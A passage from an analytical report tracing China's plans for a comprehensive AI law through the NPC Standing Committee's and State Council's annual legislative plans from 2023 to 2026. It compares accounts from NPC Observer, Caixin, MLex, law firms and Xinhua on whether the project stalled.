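Wei's next annual update fits Caixin's reading but does not confirm it, because the ministry may have made progress that the committee did not report. Several delegates had again proposed an AI law in 2025, according to a front-page report in the newspaper *Legal Daily* described in Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law* (2025). In February 2026, Wei's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals* (2026) named the AI law as an example of "closely watched legislation" on which the committee reports offered "no meaningful updates", and did not discuss it further.

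### The official plans through 2026

The State Council's annual plans are also relevant because one of its ministries is drafting the law. Most of the evidence on these plans comes from law firms and news services, not from Wei.

| Year | NPCSC | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI in the closing paragraph of Category I of the five-year plan | Draft AI law in the annual plan |
| 2024 | AI among untitled subjects for research | Draft AI law in preparation for submission |
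| 2025 | Work report promises more research on AI legislation | General promise to advance AI legislation, with no draft law listed |
| 2026 | Work report again promises research | Promise to accelerate "comprehensive legislation", with no draft law listed |

Reports differed on the State Council's 2024 entry for the AI law. Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024), a law firm's summary, said that the State Council would submit the draft that year, but the National Law Review reported only that the State Council was preparing to submit it. The 2026 plan uses similar wording for a second list of 28 drafts, which follows the 14 that the State Council intends to submit. The AI law was probably on the equivalent second list in 2024, so the failure to submit it that year was not necessarily a missed deadline.

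In 2025 the State Council no longer named a draft AI law and promised only to advance "legislative efforts for the healthy development of artificial intelligence", according to a summary by MLex (2025), a regulatory news service. This is the best evidence for Caixin's view that the project had stalled. The NPCSC's March 2025 work report was similarly general about AI. It named 34 bills for the year and mentioned AI separately, in a sentence about intensifying research on emerging sectors that also covered autonomous driving and aerospace. Wei (2025) reproduced the passage in *March 2025* without commenting on AI. A post on BABL AI's company blog, *China’s National People’s Congress Proposes Comprehensive AI Law to Support National Development*, reported that the NPCSC's final 2025 plan listed the AI law as a "preliminary review project", which is probably another translation of "backup project".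 Wei's summary of that plan doesn't mention AI.

The State Council became more ambitious again in 2026. In its plan, published on May 11, it promised to accelerate "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence", according to the translation in China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). It also promised better rules on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. So the government is pursuing both a comprehensive law and narrower rules, and Caixin was too quick to treat one as replacing the other. But the promise is in the plan's preface, and the AI law is not among the 14 drafts for submission or the 28 in preparation, so it formally ranks lower than it did in 2024.

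The State Council had already listed a draft Artificial Intelligence Law in 2024. It had also done so in 2023, according to Caixin's timeline, though that is weaker evidence because the timeline is AI-generated. Some press coverage was therefore wrong to take the May 2026 plan as the first official confirmation that China intended to pass a comprehensive AI law, although the word "comprehensive" may be new to the State Council's plans.

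The NPCSC has been more cautious. MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026) reported that its chairman, Zhao Leji, promised in March 2026 to step up research on AI-related legislation. In April, MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) described an article by Wang Hongyu, a division chief in the Legislative Affairs Commission's research office. MLex saw some new priorities in the article and continuity with earlier thinking.

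Wei published a preview of the NPCSC's 2026 plan on May 7, based on a spokesperson's summary. The plan scheduled 15 bills for further review and 19 for a first review, and the summary included no AI law. Xinhua's report on the plan's release, *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026), doesn't list one among the year's priorities either. The spokesperson did not identify the backup projects, so an AI law could be one of them. Wei had expected to cover the full plan that month, but NPC Observer's archive of plans links only to the Chinese text for 2026. Every annual plan from 2020 to 2025 has an English translation or analysis.

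The May plans are the latest traceable official statements on the AI law. The NPCSC's November 2026 review of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization agreement does not bring the domestic law closer to a first review.
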